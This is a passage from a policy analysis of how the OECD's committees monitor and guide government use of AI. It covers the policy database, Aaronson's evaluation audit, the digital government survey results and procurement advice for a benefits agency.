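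In 2024, the year GPAI merged with the OECD, GPAI's experts also studied the tools governments use to tell the public about their algorithms. The OECD report covers such tools in its Framework chapter. GPAI's delegates gave feedback on the whole report, so the transparency guidance was jointly reviewed. GPAI's experts did not co-author the guidance, but their published study could inform it.

The *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) is the only one of these products with joint authors, although these are the OECD and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. It began under Italy's presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In March 2024, G7 ministers recognised that public sectors had to be equipped to deal with AI, as Ubaldi and Zapata noted in their paper that June. The OECD and UNESCO prepared the toolkit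 to help officials turn general principles for AI into policy. It contains examples from G7 governments and describes the difficulties they met and the stages of a public sector AI project.

UNESCO has its own standard, the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, so the toolkit connects two international organisations that had each adopted principles. It is weaker evidence that the OECD's two committees co-operate. The G7's request gave the OECD a reason to write with an outside partner, but no comparable client is asking the PGC and the DPC for a joint text on AI in government.

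## Where monitoring and guidance overlap, and what they miss

The two committees also collect information separately on what governments do about AI. Officials report their AI policies to the OECD.AI website for the DPC and answer a long survey on digital government for the PGC. The OECD did not design either exercise to check whether a public agency follows the AI Principles.

### The policy database

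The DPC must report to the OECD Council on how countries carry out the Principles, and its main source is a database of national AI policies. Each reporting government names an official as its contact point. Since 2020, the secretariat has asked these officials twice a year for new policies, using a form with fields such as budget and target group. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them supplied by Adherents and the European Union, according to the OECD's 2024 report to the Council.

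The OECD replaced the database with a redesigned one in July 2025, as Price (2025) noted in *Research Tools*. It is now called the Policy Navigator and, by the OECD's latest count, covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations.

OECD analysts can edit what the contact points submit, and the Navigator displays who added and updated each entry. Entries can still be incomplete. The Navigator's entry about itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), still has "To be determined" as its overview after an analyst updated it in December 2025. The consultancy Oxera (2026) draws on the Navigator for a map of European AI policies, and for the June 2026 edition it added four policies that were missing and replaced some outdated titles and links.

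Some entries, such as the one for *AI Procurement-in-a-box*, a World Economic Forum toolkit, have a field for the AI Principles. This field links a policy to a Principle by subject but does not show that anyone has fulfilled the Principle. In its 2024 report, the OECD treated the large number of policies as proof of Adherents' "commitment and continuing efforts", although a government could announce policies without carrying them out.

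In December 2023, the secretariat also sent AIGO's delegates a questionnaire that covered difficulties in implementing the Principles. But these delegates mostly work on national AI policy and may know little about how a benefits office uses its software.

### What happened to the reported policies

*Building Trust in AI* (2023), Susan Ariel Aaronson's study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is the most thorough outside check of the database. She and a research assistant reviewed the 814 initiatives that 61 countries and the European Union had reported by August 2022. They sorted the initiatives into their own categories, compared the entries with national websites, and looked for evaluations of whether a programme had achieved its objectives.

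About 30 entries were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Governments had marked 48 of these as evaluated, but 27 of the 48 had no link to an evaluation. The other 21 links led to:

- eight reports that were not evaluations
- three error pages
- three evaluations in progress, with no stated method
- two government websites without the evaluation
- one Japanese document that Aaronson could not translate
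- four actual evaluations.

Even the four evaluations contain little about AI policy. One assessed Canada's national AI strategy, and the others covered a Canadian genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and Norway's data protection authority (in 2011). Aaronson considered all four useful and credible but not completely independent. She found no public sign that the OECD had used them to identify good practice.

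OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives had started in 2019 or 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. Aaronson objected that some programmes were decades old, and one Italian entry did date from 1969. But the old entries may also show that governments were relabelling existing research programmes as AI policy. The OECD's explanation was reasonable in 2022 but would be much weaker for the same programmes today.

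Her figures describe what governments had posted, so they probably undercount evaluations. The staff told her that contact points do not always hear from every agency, and that some report everything while others are selective. Her finding that only 41 initiatives had words like "trust" or "ethical" in their titles is less informative, because a title is a poor guide to what a policy does. The OECD listed 170 initiatives under the values-based Principles, including Canada's rules on automated decisions.

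The OECD says it has since dealt with some of the practical problems by publishing updates faster and displaying the date of the latest one. It also plans a simpler form for contact points. It did not mention evaluations when it announced these changes. The Navigator's entry about itself has fields for status, start year and whether a measure is binding, but none for results.

### An index for half of the Principles

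In February 2026, the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, which combines indicators on national AI policy into a score. Its five components match the five recommendations to governments, which cover subjects such as research funding and skills. The index has no separate components for the five values-based Principles, which apply to public agencies as AI actors.

The OECD says on its website that the Index supports monitoring of the Recommendation but is neither a country ranking nor "an absolute measure of implementation". A high score therefore does not mean that a country's agencies explain their decisions or keep their systems safe.

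The Index does connect the two committees' work. An internal steering group from the OECD directorates working on AI contributed to it, and the PGC's survey supplies two of its data points, neither of which covers how carefully governments use AI. One is whether a government has a strategy for cloud infrastructure, and the other is whether the central government uses AI in its internal work, services and policymaking.

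### The survey and the Digital Government Index

Evidence for the PGC line comes from the Survey on Digital Government, which feeds the Digital Government Index (DGI). In the first half of 2025, senior digital government officials from 36 OECD countries and six candidate countries answered 94 questions about the years 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part. The E-Leaders helped develop the method and the PGC approved it, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026).

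The secretariat checks these answers more strictly than the database entries. It compares each answer with the evidence the country provides, then checks for consistency across the survey. If an answer fails, the country has to clarify it or send more evidence, and the secretariat can amend the answer and explain why. Each government then officially approves its final responses. This should catch claims that have no supporting document, but the secretariat is still reviewing documents supplied by the government being scored.

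The OECD's Digital Government Index (DGI) is based on its 2014 standard on digital government, not on the AI Principles. It measures whether a government has the right policies and institutions, but not how many people use its services. The AI component scores governments on their strategies, oversight bodies and openness about algorithms, but also on how much they use AI. A country can therefore raise its AI score by using AI in more areas without adding safeguards.

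The 2025 results on AI appeared in the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which the PGC approved on 8 June 2026:

| What the government reported | OECD countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Uses AI in at least one area of government | 35 |
| Offers central support for buying AI | 21 |
| Requires risk assessments before deployment | 14 |
| Has internal committees that review AI use | 12 |
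| Audits AI systems after deployment | 11 |
| Has a formal transparency standard | 11 |
| Measures the impact of any use of AI | 10 |
| Has a way for citizens to give feedback or complain | 8 |
| Has an open algorithm register | 6 |

The first figure sets a low bar, since one chatbot would be enough for a country to count. The figures by type of use are more informative, with 31 countries using AI for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 in policymaking and 12 in oversight. Safeguards are much less common than AI use, and at least 21 countries use AI in government without requiring a risk assessment first.

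Half of the countries told the OECD that they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or savings, but only ten have measured the impact of any use of AI. At least eight must therefore be relying on evidence from elsewhere, such as suppliers or other countries. The OECD questions how robust that evidence is. It is preparing a guide to measuring the impact of AI projects, which would address a problem similar to the one Aaronson found in the policy database.

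The survey's yes-or-no answers can give a misleading picture of what governments do. The Netherlands is one of the six countries with an open register, although most of its government's AI systems were still missing from the register in late 2024, within the period of the survey. Where a country answers "no" because it has no national rule requiring risk assessments, an agency may still carry them out.

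The answers were also almost eighteen months out of date when the PGC approved the report. Australia, for example, has since made impact assessments compulsory for certain uses of AI.

Despite these limits, the survey provides better evidence of what governments do about the values-based Principles than the policy database does. A transparency standard relates to Principle 1.3, and a required risk assessment to Principle 1.5. The complaint figure is the closest measure of whether people can challenge a decision, though a feedback form is much less than an appeal. The OECD's discussion of the results on controls covers risk assessments, committees and audits, but not whether agencies have the ability to override or shut down a harmful system, which Principle 1.4 requires.

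### Advice for one benefits agency

The OECD's guidance also overlaps. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy an AI system that sorts claims into those it can pay quickly and those an official should examine first. The agency could start with the Principles and GOV's Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government. It could also consult the OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), which draws on a questionnaire to G7 members, and the catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI on OECD.AI.

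Its buyers might also look to the OECD's Expert Group on AI and Public Procurement. Paulo Magina, head of the OECD division responsible for procurement, traces the group to a 2024 meeting of the working party on public procurement in his slides *Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement for Integrity and Efficiency*. Like the E-Leaders, that working party is under the PGC. The expert group has more than 30 participants from 12 countries and four intergovernmental organisations. It planned a paper on buying AI for the third quarter of 2025, but it seems not to have appeared by early December 2026.

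| Source | Advice to the agency | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | Tell claimants about the AI and help them challenge its output; manage risks; be able to override the system or shut it down | Basic duties that the government has accepted |
| Framework | Use representative data; put conditions in the contract; assess the impact, then audit; consult claimants and staff | Measures specific to public bodies, with national examples |
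| G7 toolkit | Study users' needs, build a prototype, run a pilot and only then expand; monitor throughout | An order in which to do the work |
| Tools catalogue | Choose tools and metrics to test the system | Practical instruments |
| Procurement experts | No published guidance on buying AI yet | Potentially, advice on tenders and contracts |

The Principles, the Framework and the toolkit all give the same basic advice to manage risk, be open about the system and monitor its performance. The Framework and the toolkit overlap most, since both also cover strategy, data, skills, procurement and consultation. GOV worked on both and published them within a year of each other. The procurement group is also on the PGC side. Much of the duplication is therefore within one committee line, so closer co-operation between the PGC and the DPC would not remove it.

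None of the advice is flatly contradictory, but the emphasis differs. The OECD and UNESCO warn in the toolkit that concerns about AI may outweigh its benefits in certain areas, while GOV counts failure to adopt AI as a risk in the Framework. An agency could use the first to justify dropping an AI project and the second to justify going ahead. For a project involving welfare benefit claims, the toolkit's caution is the better starting point, because a wrongly delayed payment can leave someone without rent money. Following the Framework's advice to match controls to the level of risk leads to a similar result.

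The agency would also find more than one kind of impact assessment. The toolkit presents UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, while GOV uses Canada's as an example. An agency that completed both would probably answer many of the same questions twice. It would do better to use whichever its national law requires and check it for gaps.

The agency has to combine several texts to plan for switching the system off. The Principles require a way to do this, but the Framework has no measure devoted to it. The OECD's 2026 chapter on AI in government warns that contracts may not deal properly with audits, monitoring and exit arrangements. The agency could therefore write Principle 1.4 into the contract, giving itself the right to suspend the system immediately and requiring the supplier to provide the data needed to process claims by hand.

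The agency might also be confused by the 2025 report's section on *AI in public procurement*, which covers using AI to run procurement, for example to help write tender documents, rather than buying AI systems. Magina's slides cover both. He cautions that buying AI is "much more than a simple IT acquisition" because it can bring unforeseen costs and affect how the whole organisation makes decisions.

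The OECD has also launched an AI Policy Toolkit under GPAI, with an AI-powered search for policy examples, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. The toolkit is for policymakers, so it would be more useful to a ministry that writes the rules than to an agency that buys an AI system.

Having several guides makes sense because a buyer needs tender criteria, a data scientist needs a way to measure bias, and a minister needs to know what other countries have put into law. A single text for all of them would be very long or too general to use. But readers have to work out how the guides fit together, which is hardest for small administrations. The OECD also has to update each guide when the Principles change, and it can miss some updates, as with GOV's outdated summary of Principle 1.4.

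The OECD has repeated its sound general advice about risk several times, which does little harm. It has not yet published finished guidance on buying AI, the specialised advice this agency most needs. That gap is more serious, because 15 of the 36 countries surveyed offer their agencies no central support for buying AI.

### Which countries each system covers

Differences in membership also affect what the OECD can know. The 2025 DGI covers 40 of the 46 countries that had accepted the AI Recommendation by the time of the 2024 report. It leaves out Germany, the United States, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. It also includes Bulgaria and Croatia, which had not accepted the Recommendation by then.

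The policy database has a much wider reach. The governments that Aaronson counted in 2022 included China, India, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, so a country does not have to accept the Recommendation to report its policies. Germany and the United States were also on her list, so the OECD has a record of their policies, but it has no comparable survey answers from them for 2025 on risk assessments or audits. This is a large gap in any claim about how OECD governments use AI, given the size of the US federal government.

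The OECD.AI Index covers only OECD members for now, although the OECD hopes to add other Adherents and GPAI members as data become available. India, for example, can help approve GPAI's guidance but has no score in either index.

The survey also covers only central and federal government, but in many countries local authorities pay some benefits. If a city ran the agency that bought the claims system, the Principles would apply in full, but the DGI would not count the agency's safeguards.
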